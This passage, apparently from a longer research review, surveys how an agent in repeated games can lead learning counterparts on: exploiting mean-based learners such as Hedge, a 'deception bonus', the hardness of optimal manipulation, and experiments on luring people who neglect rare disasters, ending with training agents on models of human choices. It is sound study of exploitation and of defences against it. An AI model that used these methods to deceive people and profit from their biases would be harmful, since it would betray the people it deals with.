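| Win-stay, lose-shift | $2n^2-2n+1$ | 13 | 181 |
| Follow-the-leader (learning phase only) | $(3^n-1)/2+1$ | 14 | 29,525 |

Follow-the-leader takes longest because the agent has to outweigh the entire history before the counterpart will react to a new move. The agent must play the first move once, the second 3 times, the third 9 times, and so on. After that, the agent still makes occasional prediction errors. The exponential growth disappears against a version that looks back only a fixed number of rounds.

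In all these cases, the player with the habit eventually loses close to one point a round, in games where a player who randomises properly would break even. Real players follow their habits less consistently. If a rock-paper-scissors player follows a habit 70% of the time and otherwise picks a move at random, an agent that has learned the habit still wins 0.7 points a round on average, though it would need more rounds to learn it.

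An agent that knows the rule its counterpart follows can't always exploit it. In Blum and Dutz's counterexample, the counterpart plays the same move every round and the agent can't see its own payoffs. The agent can predict the move perfectly, but because the counterpart never reacts to anything, the agent can't learn which move beats it and can't guarantee a single win. Only the hidden payoffs protect the counterpart. If the agent could see its score, it would try each move in turn until one won, and then repeat it.

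Prediction without knowledge of the payoffs can even be harmful. Blum and Dutz constructed a six-move game in which an agent correctly predicts every move of a myopic best responder using a slightly wrong table of which move beats which. The counterpart's play never contradicts the table. The agent expects to win every round, but it loses two of every three rounds and ties the other. In another case, two possible counterparts behave identically. One plays the best reply to the agent's last move in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and the other plays the worst reply in a version with wins and losses reversed. The agent could beat either if it knew which it faced, but every winning reply to one loses to the other. A test showing that an agent predicts its counterpart well therefore does not show that the agent profits.

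### Leading a learner on

An opponent's habit stays the same while the agent learns it, but an opponent that is also learning will change its behavior, and the agent can influence what the opponent learns.

In a variant of the earlier deal, the agent chooses each round whether the counterpart gains 5 or loses 100. The counterpart still recalls five rounds at random from the whole history. For the first 63% of the game, the agent pays out 5 every round, and the counterpart always accepts because it has only gains to recall. After that, every deal costs the counterpart 100. It is certain to accept the first of these, but its acceptance rate falls gradually to 10% as losses make up more of the history. By the same kind of calculation as before, the agent averages 10.1 a round over a long game, nearly double what it earns from the best constant offer. People would probably be harder to fool this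 way than the model, since they tend to change course after a surprise.

Deng and colleagues showed that agents can exploit much more capable learners in a similar way. Their result applies to mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well behind another's. Formally, if an action trails by more than $\gamma T$ in a game of $T$ rounds, the learner plays it with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Several standard algorithms are mean-based. The best known is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, which plays each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the action's total past payoff and $\eta$ sets how strongly Hedge reacts to differences in payoff. With a suitable $\eta$, Hedge has no external regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best single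 action would have done.

The following game is theirs, except that the table has a fixed 0.1 where they use a shrinking bonus. The agent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent wants to play Bottom while the counterpart plays Right. But if the agent announced a mix that plays Bottom more than half the time, the counterpart's best response would be Mid, and the agent would get −2. If the agent plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. So the Stackelberg value is 0.

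Now suppose the agent plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500. For simplicity, assume the counterpart always chooses the action that would have earned it the most so far. The table shows these running totals.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the counterpart plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

During the first 500 rounds, Left looks best and the agent earns nothing. After the agent switches to Bottom, Left still looks best for another 50 rounds. Right then looks best, and the agent earns 2 a round for the remaining 450 rounds. Its total is 900, or 0.9 a round, although its Stackelberg value in this game is 0. The average approaches 1 as the bonus shrinks.

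The counterpart should have been playing Mid, which gives it 1 point per round against Bottom. But the agent had spent the first half of the game lowering Mid's cumulative payoff to -500, which made Mid look like a bad response, and that total only returns to zero as the game ends. Deng and colleagues proved that the same two-phase plan works against any mean-based learner.

Whether the counterpart was exploited depends on the benchmark. Its total of 0 equals what it would have earned by best responding to the announced even mix. No single action played throughout would have earned it more, so its external regret is also zero. But it earned 450 points less than it would have if it had noticed the switch and moved to Mid.

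This sort of manipulation can also happen in auctions. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) describes a 2018 result that when a bidder in a repeated auction uses certain low-regret algorithms, the auctioneer can take everything the item is worth to the bidder.

### The swap-regret cap

Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action, so it captures a loss that external regret does not. In the 450 rounds when the counterpart played Right, the agent always played Bottom. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained the counterpart 450 points, so its swap regret is 450 and grows in proportion to the length of the game. A counterpart with low swap regret could not have kept playing this way.

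Deng and colleagues proved that such a counterpart limits the agent to about its Stackelberg value in every game. We can see why by sorting the rounds by the counterpart's action and looking at the agent's average mix within each group. There are two possibilities.

- The counterpart's action was not a best response to that mix. Then a replacement would have gained something in every round of the group on average, so a counterpart with low swap regret can only have a small number of such rounds.
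- The action was a best response to the mix. Then the agent's average payoff in the group is no more than the Stackelberg value, because that value is by definition the most the agent can get from any pairing of a mix with a best response to it.

The groups together give at most $VT$ plus a term that grows more slowly than $T$. In the game above, the agent could keep this counterpart on Right only by playing Top in about half of those rounds, so it would lose 2 about as often as it gained 2.

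If the counterpart has only two actions, low external regret is enough. The only other swap exchanges both actions at once, and its gain is the sum of the gains from the two single replacements, so it can't be large if they are both small. This covers the contract game, in which a buyer can only accept or refuse. Any buyer with no external regret holds the seller to about 2.5 a round in the long run. The careless buyer, who gave the seller 3 by accepting everything, had high external regret, because refusing every contract would have saved it 1 a round. Low external regret is also enough in games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

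Hartline describes Blum and Mansour's general method for turning any algorithm with no external regret into one with no swap regret, which provides this kind of protection. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* notes that, for players without budgets, low swap regret is in a precise sense both necessary and sufficient for protection.

The cap applies to long games. Even for external regret, which is easier to control, Hartline's bound for Hedge is $2\sqrt{\ln k / T}$ per round over $T$ rounds when a player has $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. With three actions, the bound is 0.21 per round after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. An agent that meets each customer a few dozen times could stay well above its Stackelberg value without contradicting the theorem.

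The cap also does not extend to several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* considers a marketplace owner facing many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. Even if each seller has low swap regret, the owner may still gain by manipulating them as a group. The paper constructs algorithms that prevent this if every seller adopts them. However, these algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast method exists in general.

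### The deception bonus

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, put a number on what an agent gains by leading a counterpart on. They define non-deceptive play as following a fixed mixed strategy that everyone knows about. The best such strategy earns the Stackelberg value $V$ each round. The deception bonus is whatever the best possible sequence of actions earns beyond that:

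$$D = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_A(a_t, b_t) - T\,V$$

Here $b_t$ is the counterpart's response to the agent's actions before round $t$. If the counterpart randomises, $u_A$ is an average. Under this definition, a pool shark who plays badly until money is at stake is being deceptive, but a poker player who bluffs at random is not, as long as the frequency of bluffs is fixed and public.

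The counterparts are count-based learners, such as follow-the-leader, which react only to how often the agent has used each action and ignore the order. One of the games amounts to guessing a coin. The agent shows heads or tails. The counterpart either guesses, winning 1 from the agent if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes, which gives the agent nothing and the counterpart a tiny reward. If the agent chose a side at random with equal odds, it would average zero, and no announced mix does better. Instead, the agent alternates, starting with tails.

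| Round | Agent shows | Counterpart | Reason | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | Guesses heads | No history, so it takes the first option | 1 |
| 2 | Heads | Guesses tails | Tails is ahead | 1 |
| 3 | Tails | Passes | Heads and tails are level | 0 |
| 4 | Heads | Guesses tails | Tails is ahead | 1 |
| 5 | Tails | Passes | Heads and tails are level | 0 |

The last two rows repeat for the rest of the game. After 100 rounds the agent has 51 points, and the counterpart has not guessed correctly once. The pattern is very simple and obvious from the order of the moves, but a count-based learner can't detect it because it keeps only a tally.

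This example depends on the counterpart both being predictable and ignoring order. The game is almost zero-sum, so a learner with no external regret would have lost very little per round in the long run. Follow-the-leader does not guarantee no external regret, and Hartline points out that no deterministic algorithm can, because an opponent can always make the algorithm's next choice the wrong one.

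In the coin game, the agent could have found its winning sequence without planning, by working out the counterpart's next guess and showing the other side. This method doesn't always work. Ahmadi and colleagues give a second game, shown here with 10 in place of their arbitrarily large payoff.

| | Counterpart guards | Counterpart trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent collects | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |

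Collecting earns the agent more than waiting, whatever the counterpart does. But if the agent always collects, a follow-the-leader counterpart learns to guard, and the agent earns 1 a round. If the agent waits first, trusting takes the lead, so the counterpart trusts in the next round and the agent earns 10 by collecting. The counterpart then guards again, because guarding yields slightly more than 1, which breaks ties in its favor. The agent responds by waiting once more. Alternating this way earns the agent an average of 5 a round. The counterpart earns nothing, compared with 1 a round against an agent that always collects.

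The agent loses the difference between 1 and 5 by being short-sighted. It doesn't need deception to earn the higher amount, because announcing an even mix to a best responder would also earn it about 5, so the Stackelberg value is already that high. The example shows that an agent rewarded only for the current round has no reason to wait and would never discover the better plan. Testing an agent trained that way is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would behave if trained to value later rounds.

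Planning takes little computation when the game is small. A count-based learner's next move depends only on the tally of the agent's past actions, so the agent can work through all possible tallies. To find the best total payoff for reaching a given tally, the agent considers each action that could have come last, adds that action's payoff to the best total for the tally just before it, and keeps the largest sum. Over 100 rounds, there are about 5,000 tallies with two actions, 177,000 with three, and 47 trillion with ten. If the learner responds only to the last few rounds, the agent can list the possible recent histories instead.

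The small-sample learner is also count-based, since its chance of recalling a loss depends only on how many losses there have been. The best schedule can therefore be calculated for the deal that pays 5 or costs 100. Over a long game, the agent should make one deal in 21 costly for the first two-thirds of the game and every deal costly after that, which earns it 10.5 a round. The cruder plan of offering generous deals first and costly ones later earned 10.1.

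Ahmadi and colleagues also measured how common a large bonus is, running 500 trials per setting with a follow-the-leader counterpart and random payoffs between −1 and 1. In zero-sum games, the average bonus was substantial and rose with the number of actions. In games where both players could gain, it stayed low, probably because the agent could already do well by openly steering both sides to a good outcome. In both types of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. These results suggest that testers should focus mostly on competitive settings, although random payoffs are a poor guide to any particular market.

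### Why the best manipulation is hard to find

These examples all have short solutions, but in general there may not be one. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a near-optimal sequence against Hedge, even when the agent knows both players' payoffs and the exact learning rule. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. The shortfall from the optimum is a constant amount per round, so it doesn't fade in a longer game.

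Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended the result to every deterministic mean-based learner whose $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough, and showed that allowing the agent to randomise doesn't help. Their proof builds a game around the hard problem of finding a large set of unlinked points in a network. The agent gains from a point in two stages. It first "activates" the point, which draws the counterpart towards a matching action, and then "harvests" it. If the agent has activated two linked points, an alarm action becomes more attractive to the counterpart, and harvesting no longer benefits the agent. The agent's best plan is to activate a large set of unlinked points, so any algorithm that could find near-optimal plans could also solve the network problem.

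In zero-sum games, by contrast, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an agent that can compute a no-regret learner's current mix can play nearly optimally by best responding to it every round. The agent's total shortfall is no larger than the learner's regret. Follow-the-leader does not guarantee low regret, and Ahmadi and colleagues proved that playing optimally against it is hard even in zero-sum games.

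A biased counterpart is still vulnerable despite these theorems, because they concern near-optimal plans and an agent can do a great deal of harm with a mediocre one. In the game with Top and Bottom, the agent only had to switch halfway through. Assos and colleagues based their proof on a version of the travelling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2. The known difficulty in that problem is guaranteeing a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest, but a tour 1% too long would still be useful.

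Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis state that their hardness result is worst-case and relies on specially constructed games that grow with the number of rounds. In their construction, a network of 100 points produces a game with 201 actions for the agent and more than 600 million rounds. They leave open whether the difficulty would survive small random changes to the payoffs. Assos and colleagues list several settings with known efficient methods for exploiting learners, including auctions, contracts, persuasion, some games with two actions per player, and counterparts with short memories. A seller deciding how much risk to put in a contract is in one of these easier settings, and against a small-sample learner the seller has only one number to choose.

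Difficulty matters more for an agent that has to find its plan by trial and error. Ahmadi and colleagues constructed a game in which the agent has only five actions and earns nothing until it has used four of them in exactly the right proportions. With the prime numbers they chose for the payoffs, that takes 12,901 rounds. An agent learning from rewards would get no signal before then and would almost certainly never find the right sequence. The constant offer is easy to find this way, because every small increase in $p$ up to 21% raises the average reward.

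### When the counterpart's payoffs are unknown

Most of the results so far also assume that the agent knows the counterpart's payoffs. Deng and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, an agent with this knowledge can earn roughly its Stackelberg value from any learner with no external regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that an agent without it may be unable to earn this value. The paper constructs two games with the same payoffs for the agent but different payoffs for the counterpart. Whatever method the agent uses, there is a no-regret learner that lets it earn its Stackelberg value in one game but keeps it below that value by a constant amount per round in the other.

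The learner does this by hiding which game it is in. A no-regret learner can make mistakes as long as their share of the total shrinks toward zero, and it can choose those mistakes to make its payoffs hard to infer.

Few real counterparts would be so cunning, and the agent can regain its advantage with a little information about how the counterpart learns. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. In one, the counterpart has two actions and always shifts its mix towards a higher payoff. In the other, it uses a standard learning rule with known settings. In both, the agent can spend a small fraction of the game probing, estimate where the counterpart would switch from one action to another, and then commit to a mix slightly on the safe side of that boundary. Ahmadi and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know which learning rule the counterpart uses. If the agent has a short list of possible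 rules, it can test the best plan for each and favour those that yield higher payoffs. In a long game, this secures at least about half the optimal payoff, provided that the counterpart's memory is short and a neutral action can clear it.

Probing can still be slow. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history, so the agent may need to keep up a new behaviour for many rounds before it sees any reaction. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, cite a result that against some of these learners, the number of rounds needed to find a near-Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions. They show that an accurate simulator of the counterpart reduces this to a polynomial number in a large class of games. A learner model could serve as such a simulator, and a company with extensive records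 of its customers' decisions may already have the data to build one.

The agent's simulator may also be inaccurate. Handina and colleagues studied predictions of the counterpart's payoffs that might be wrong, and proved that in general an agent can't guarantee both near-Stackelberg earnings when the prediction is good and low regret when it is bad. The two-stage deal illustrates how much an agent can lose by relying on a bad model. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent gives up about 3,160 before it imposes its first loss. If the counterpart quits after that loss, the agent recovers 100 of it.

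## Whether people learn to exploit each other's biases

An opponent who knows exactly how a small-sample learner chooses can profit steadily from it. Two people playing a game start without that knowledge, so each has to work out the other's weakness from the results, usually with no hint that one exists. Plonsky and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people learn to exploit an opponent who underweights rare events. They also tested whether players who lose money because of this bias unlearn it.

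An earlier experiment had shown that the bias persists when people interact with each other. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) had groups play a repeated game modelled on a pandemic, and people clearly preferred the reckless option. But every player faced the rare event, so nobody could profit from someone else's neglect of it.

### Two games that differ in one lottery

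In the newer experiments, two players choose at the same time in each round. Player 1 (the counterpart) picks OUT, which pays nothing, or IN. Player 2 (the agent) picks LEFT or RIGHT, which determines what Player 1 gets from choosing IN.

| Choices | Player 1 in Rare Disasters | Player 1 in Rare Treasures | Player 2 in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN, LEFT | 5 (90%) or −100 (10%) | −10 (95%) or 100 (5%) | 5 |
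| IN, RIGHT | −5 | −5 | More than 5 |
| OUT, LEFT | 0 | 0 | A loss |
| OUT, RIGHT | 0 | 0 | A smaller loss |

The lottery is worth −5.5 on average in Rare Disasters and −4.5 in Rare Treasures, so Player 1 does best to stay out of both. RIGHT pays Player 2 more than LEFT whatever Player 1 does, so LEFT is a dominated action. If the game lasted one round, Player 1 would stay out, and Player 2 would play RIGHT and take a loss.

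Player 2 earns something only when Player 1 comes in, and few people will come in to lose 5 for certain. In Rare Disasters, when Player 2 chooses LEFT, Player 1 gains 5 points in nine rounds out of ten, so someone who gives too little weight to the tenth will want to play. Choosing LEFT earns Player 2 slightly less in the current round, so a Player 2 who considered only that round would never do it. Player 2 recovers the loss only if Player 1 keeps coming back.

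LEFT is also slightly worse for Player 1 than RIGHT, by half a point on average. The action that looks generous does more harm.

In Rare Treasures, LEFT usually gives Player 1 a loss of 10 points and, rarely, a large gain. A player who neglects the rare gain will find LEFT less attractive than the certain loss of 5, so Player 2 can't use LEFT to entice Player 1. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games, so if Player 2 chooses LEFT more often in Rare Disasters, the cause must be Player 1's lottery or how Player 1 responds to it.

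### What the players did

Participants in Experiment 1 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each pair played one of the two games for 60 rounds. The full description of the game, including the odds, stayed on the screen throughout. After each round, both players saw all the choices and payoffs, as well as what their other action would have paid. A point was worth one cent, and the bonus depended on one randomly chosen round. The instructions explained the payoffs but didn't mention biases.

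Experiment 2 used another online platform, and Experiment 3 took place in a laboratory at the Technion in Israel, with students as participants. In both, participants played the two games in varying order, with a new partner for the second, and had to correctly answer a question about each game's payoffs before starting it.

| | Pairs (Disasters, Treasures) | IN, Disasters | IN, Treasures | LEFT, Disasters | LEFT, Treasures |
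|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 39, 31 | 62.7% | 32.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% |
| Experiment 2 | 43, 42 | 56.3% | 37.3% | 50.6% | 42.9% |
| Experiment 3 | 32, 32 | 38.7% | 18.9% | 50.2% | 44.6% |

Player 1's behavior is the clearer result. In every experiment, people in that role entered more often when the lottery had a rare disaster than when it had a rare treasure, by 20 to 31 percentage points. Kindness towards Player 2 doesn't explain this gap, because it would have raised entry in both games. Neither does a taste for risk, which would have favoured Rare Treasures, the game with the bigger prize and the better average. The students were more cautious overall, but the gap between the games was about as large for them as for the online players in Experiment 2.

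In Rare Disasters, Player 1 lost an average of 3.9 points per entry in Experiment 1, 6.1 in Experiment 2 and 5.6 in Experiment 3. Players in Experiment 1 were lucky, given the odds, to lose so little. Their entry rate in Rare Disasters stayed roughly level over the 60 rounds, while in Rare Treasures people gradually learned to stay out. Even in the round right after seeing the lottery produce −100, Player 1 went in 86 times out of 128.

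Player 2's behavior is harder to interpret. In Experiment 1, Player 2 chose LEFT 49.9% of the time in the first 12 rounds and 65.8% in the last 12. In the other two experiments, Player 2 chose LEFT about 50% of the time on average, no different from chance.

### Whether Player 2 was exploiting anyone

Player 1 did worse than they would have by staying out, so the third condition for exploitation holds. The second condition also seems to hold in Experiment 1. Average payoffs there were closer to the payoffs from always playing IN and LEFT than to those from always playing OUT and RIGHT, so Player 2 did better than the one-round solution predicts. It remains unclear whether Player 2's choices depended on Player 1's bias.

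The best evidence that people learned to exploit each other's biases is the rise in LEFT choices in Experiment 1. After every round, the screen showed Player 2 that RIGHT would have paid more. Following that feedback alone would have led players towards RIGHT, but they moved towards LEFT. They had to be responding to something the feedback left out, most plausibly that Player 1 was more likely to enter after LEFT. LEFT was also 21 percentage points more common in Rare Disasters than in Rare Treasures (95% confidence interval 7 to 36).

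The later experiments weaken this considerably. The gap between the two games shrinks to 8 points in Experiment 2 and 6 in Experiment 3. Experiment 1 had a margin of error of ±14 points with a similar number of pairs, so gaps this small could well be chance, although comparing the same people across both games should narrow the margin somewhat. People also chose LEFT more than 40% of the time even in Rare Treasures, where it was no use as bait, so most of the LEFT choices in Experiments 2 and 3 probably had some other cause.

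Confusion is one possible explanation, because a player who doesn't understand the game and clicks at random will choose LEFT half the time. In Experiment 1, 37% of participants got at least one of the two comprehension questions wrong, though Player 1's entry rates differed by almost as much among those who got both right. Confusion is a poor explanation for a rate that climbs in one game, and the later experiments screened for it. An average of 50% could also come either from everyone choosing at random or from half the players always luring and the other half never luring.

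Altruism is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. When Player 1 plays IN and Player 2 plays LEFT, both get 5 points in nine rounds out of ten. To a Player 2 who also neglects the rare disaster, this looks like a fair deal. Such a player would choose LEFT more often in Rare Disasters than in Rare Treasures, where LEFT usually makes the partner lose 10 points, and so would produce the same gap as a player exploiting the partner's bias. But this player would be just as willing to choose LEFT with an unbiased partner, which fails the first condition for exploitation. Only a Player 2 who worked out the average payoffs and cared about Player 1 would have chosen RIGHT.

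Reciprocity could produce the gap too. Player 1 goes in more often in Rare Disasters, so a Player 2 who returns the favour by playing LEFT after each entry will play it more often there. The last round could help separate the two motives, because a Player 2 who plays LEFT only to bring Player 1 back has no reason to play it when no rounds remain, while a grateful one still might. Another test would be to change partners every round. Plonsky and colleagues plan to run this version and expect LEFT to become rarer, because a future partner wouldn't know that Player 2 had played it.

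Experiment 1 is reasonable evidence that some people learn, without prompting, to lure a partner who neglects rare disasters. The other two experiments suggest that this is far from universal, and show that people who could have profited from the bias often failed to. In one condition of Experiment 2, a passive Player 2 had to play LEFT every round, and Player 1 went in 74.7% of the time. Against real opponents, who chose RIGHT about half the time, Player 1 went in 56.3% of the time, so playing LEFT more consistently would have drawn Player 1 in more often.

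### The REALS model

That condition was one of three in Experiments 2 and 3, which Plonsky and colleagues designed to separate Player 1's motives. In the Individual condition, Player 1 faced the lottery alone. In the Dictator condition, entering also gave 5 points to the passive Player 2. The Strategic condition was the full game. These are the rates of IN from Experiment 2:

| Condition | Rare Disasters | Rare Treasures |
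|---|---|---|
| Individual | 68.7% | 27.4% |
| Dictator | 74.7% | 46.3% |
| Strategic | 56.3% | 37.3% |

The bias is just as strong when there is no opponent. Adding a recipient raised entry substantially in Rare Treasures but hardly at all in Rare Disasters, which seems odd if people simply like being kind.

The Reciprocal Altruistic Sampler, or REALS, explains this. It is a model of Player 1 in which OUT is always worth 0 and IN is worth the sum of three parts:

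$$U(\text{IN}) = U_{\text{payoff}} + U_{\text{social}} + U_{\text{strategic}}$$

The first part is the average payoff of IN in a small sample of past rounds, whose size varies at random from 1 to a maximum $\kappa$. The second is a bonus for being friendly, which is fixed for each person but differs between people. The third is a penalty that applies only if Player 2 chose RIGHT in the previous round. The player chooses IN if the total is above 0.

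Suppose Player 1 has a friendliness bonus of 12 and recalls five rounds, all played against LEFT. In Rare Disasters, the bonus doesn't change the player's choice. Five ordinary rounds average 5, so the player would go in without it. If one of the five was a disaster, the average is −16, so the player stays out even with it. In Rare Treasures, five ordinary rounds average −10, and the bonus raises this to 2. The player therefore goes in, but would have stayed out if nobody else had benefited.

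The researchers first estimated $\kappa$ from the people who played alone, then the friendliness from the Dictator condition, and finally the penalty from the full game. Each time, they fitted the model to four-fifths of the participants and predicted the rest. The best value of $\kappa$ was 10 in both experiments. Over a long history, a player who recalls between 1 and 10 rounds would enter about 59% of the time in Rare Disasters and 24% in Rare Treasures, somewhat below the observed 68.7% and 27.4%.

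In Experiment 3, the friendliness and the penalty were both close to zero. The students went in about as often whether or not someone else gained from it, 44% of the time across the two games. The researchers had expected more generosity in a laboratory than online, and suggest that young students may be more selfish than the older online participants. The students still went in less when Player 2 was a real opponent, but in the model this is explained by the losses they suffered whenever that opponent chose RIGHT, without assuming a wish to punish.

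REALS ignores the odds on the screen and learns only from outcomes. It also can't explain why people in Rare Treasures went in less often after seeing a gain of 100 than after seeing a loss of 10. Its main limitation for the question of exploitation is that it describes only Player 1. Its good fit supports the claim that Player 1, the victim, relies on small samples, but it isn't evidence about what Player 2 had understood.

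### Patients and doctors

Plonsky and colleagues suggest that the Rare Disasters game could explain some medical overtreatment. A patient with a minor illness that will pass without treatment decides whether to see a doctor (IN) or stay at home (OUT). The doctor knows that treatment is unnecessary and can say so (RIGHT) or prescribe something anyway (LEFT). The patient prefers getting a treatment to being sent home. The treatment is usually harmless but occasionally does serious harm. The doctor would rather not overtreat, but prefers it to having no patients.

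If patients neglect the rare harm, they will favour doctors who prescribe, and some doctors will respond by prescribing. The doctors don't have to be greedy or even aware of the patients' bias. The same could happen with financial advisers, private tutors and car mechanics. This example is only an illustration, because the experiments involved no doctors. Fees for each procedure or fear of lawsuits could lead to the same prescriptions.

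### Whether people can exploit a simple bot

Rock-paper-scissors allows a more controlled test, because researchers can program one side. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had 40 people each play 360 rounds, split into four blocks. In two of the blocks, the computer's moves were random. In the other two, the computer switched 70% of the time to the move that its previous one would have beaten, such as from rock to scissors, and played at random the rest of the time.

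People won, lost and drew about a third of the rounds each against the random computer, but won 49.4% and lost 23.6% against the predictable one. A second experiment with a different rule produced a win rate of about 47%. To win, people often had to abandon a move that had just succeeded or repeat one that had just drawn, and they did so even though it goes against win-stay, lose-shift.

The participants' net gain was 0.26 wins a round, a little over a third of the maximum of 0.7 against a habit followed 70% of the time. They had also heard at the outset that the computer would "play in a certain way", a strong hint to look for a pattern. The result is evidence that people can exploit a simple bias when they know there is something to find.

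People are much worse at exploiting complicated patterns than simple ones. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) tested people against bots that followed patterns of varying complexity. People readily exploited a bot that tended to play, say, rock after paper, but had little success when the bot's next move depended on a combination of earlier events. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) raises the possibility that people never think to check for the right pattern.

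The same limit applies when both players are human. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021) analyses 58 pairs of people who played 300 rounds against each other. The players' moves contained complex patterns, but their opponents profited only from simple ones.

That paper also separates how predictable a player is from how much an opponent can gain from it. Suppose one player chooses rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%, and another chooses rock 60%, paper 10% and scissors 30%. They are equally predictable by the standard measure, entropy, and the best reply to both is to play paper every time. Against the first player, this gains a net 0.5 wins a round, because only the rare scissors beats it. Against the second it gains 0.3, a difference that a tester who measured only predictability would miss.

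### Whether people escape a bot that exploits them

Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, reversed the roles by having bots try to exploit people. They recruited 194 students and dropped two. The rest each played 300 rounds against one of eight bots. Each bot kept a running count of one kind of pattern in the student's moves, used it to predict the next move, and played the move that would beat it. The students knew nothing about their opponent. A win added 3 points and a loss subtracted 1, and both players' scores stayed on the screen.

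The simplest bots each kept three counts. One bot counted how often the student moved "up" to the move that beats their last one, moved "down" to the move that loses to it, or repeated it. More complex bots kept separate counts for different situations.

| Counts kept | Example of the pattern | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The student tends to move up | The students, against both bots |
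| 9 | The student's shifts depend on whether they won, lost or tied | The students against one bot, and no clear winner against the other two |
| 27 | The student's next move depends on their last two | All three bots |

Students finished ahead of the simplest bots in 39 of 47 games. They could have done this by anticipating the bots' predictions, which were based on counts of the students' past moves. Suppose a student usually moves up. After a rock, the bot predicts paper and plays scissors, so the student can win by repeating rock. As the repeats accumulate, the bot will start to predict rock and play paper, and the student can switch to scissors.

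Against the two most successful bots, 38 of 46 students lost. Average results ranged from about 50 more wins for the student to about 50 more for the bot. The more strongly people had shown a pattern when playing each other, the better the bots did with it (correlation 0.96). Brockbank and Vul checked whether the losing students had given up, but students reported similar effort and motivation whichever bot they had faced.

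The losers could have broken even on average by playing randomly, without finding the pattern. In Sundvall and Dyson's experiment, people as a group came fairly close to random play when the computer played randomly, and roughly a quarter showed no detectable habit of staying or shifting. The students facing the complex bots could see that they were behind, but most still didn't play unpredictably enough to stop losing.

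Complexity may not be the whole explanation. The bots that kept more counts also used more information about each situation, so the students may have struggled to process it even if they could remember it. Brockbank and Vul suggest displaying the bot's strategy on screen during the game, so that players wouldn't have to remember it and researchers could see whether they can work out a reply.

### Why a rare loss is harder to notice

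A bot that finishes 50 wins ahead over 300 rounds gains a net win every six rounds on average. If a third of the rounds are ties, its opponent loses five rounds for every three it wins. The opponent would need about 90 rounds to distinguish this deficit from bad luck by the usual standard of two standard errors.

In Rare Disasters, a Player 1 who always goes in against LEFT loses an average of 5.5 points a round, but individual results vary so much that the loss would take about 130 rounds to stand out. The game lasts only 60 rounds, so the loss is harder to detect statistically, although the difference isn't enormous.

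It is much larger for someone who judges by a few remembered rounds. If both victims recall five rounds at random, the rock-paper-scissors player will remember more losses than wins 58% of the time and more wins than losses only 23% of the time. Player 1 will remember five straight wins 59% of the time. The rock-paper-scissors player will therefore usually feel that they are losing, while Player 1 will usually feel that they are doing well.

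Both problems get worse when the large loss is rarer. If it came once in 100 rounds instead of once in 10, and was 1,045 points so that the average stayed at −5.5, players would need about 1,400 rounds to distinguish the average loss from chance. In a game of 60 rounds, 55% of players would never see the large loss and would finish 300 points ahead.

Player 1 could have avoided this by doing a simple calculation with the odds shown on the screen. But the game also makes it hard to see who is responsible. In rock-paper-scissors, the loser sees the winning move each time, whereas in Rare Disasters the damage comes from a lottery, just after Player 2 has made what looks like the friendlier choice. The other choice, RIGHT, looks hostile because it always takes 5 points from Player 1.

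In Experiment 1, people in the role of Player 1 went in much more often after LEFT than after RIGHT, which rewarded Player 2 for the action that gave Player 1 the lower average payoff. This response could teach even a Player 2 who had never thought about rare events to keep choosing LEFT.

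## Training an agent to exploit human choices

Some people learned to exploit a partner's neglect of rare disasters within 60 rounds, and many did not. A computer program can practise for much longer, but practising on people is slow and expensive. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead trained programs on a model of human behaviour, then tested them on real people.

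### Practising on a model of people

In the first of the method's two stages, the researchers record people doing a task in its ordinary form and fit a recurrent neural network to the record. The network keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers (at most ten in this study) that it updates every round to summarise what has happened so far. It takes in the person's last action, the reward that followed and anything new on the screen, and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to what people did. The trained network is called a learner model.

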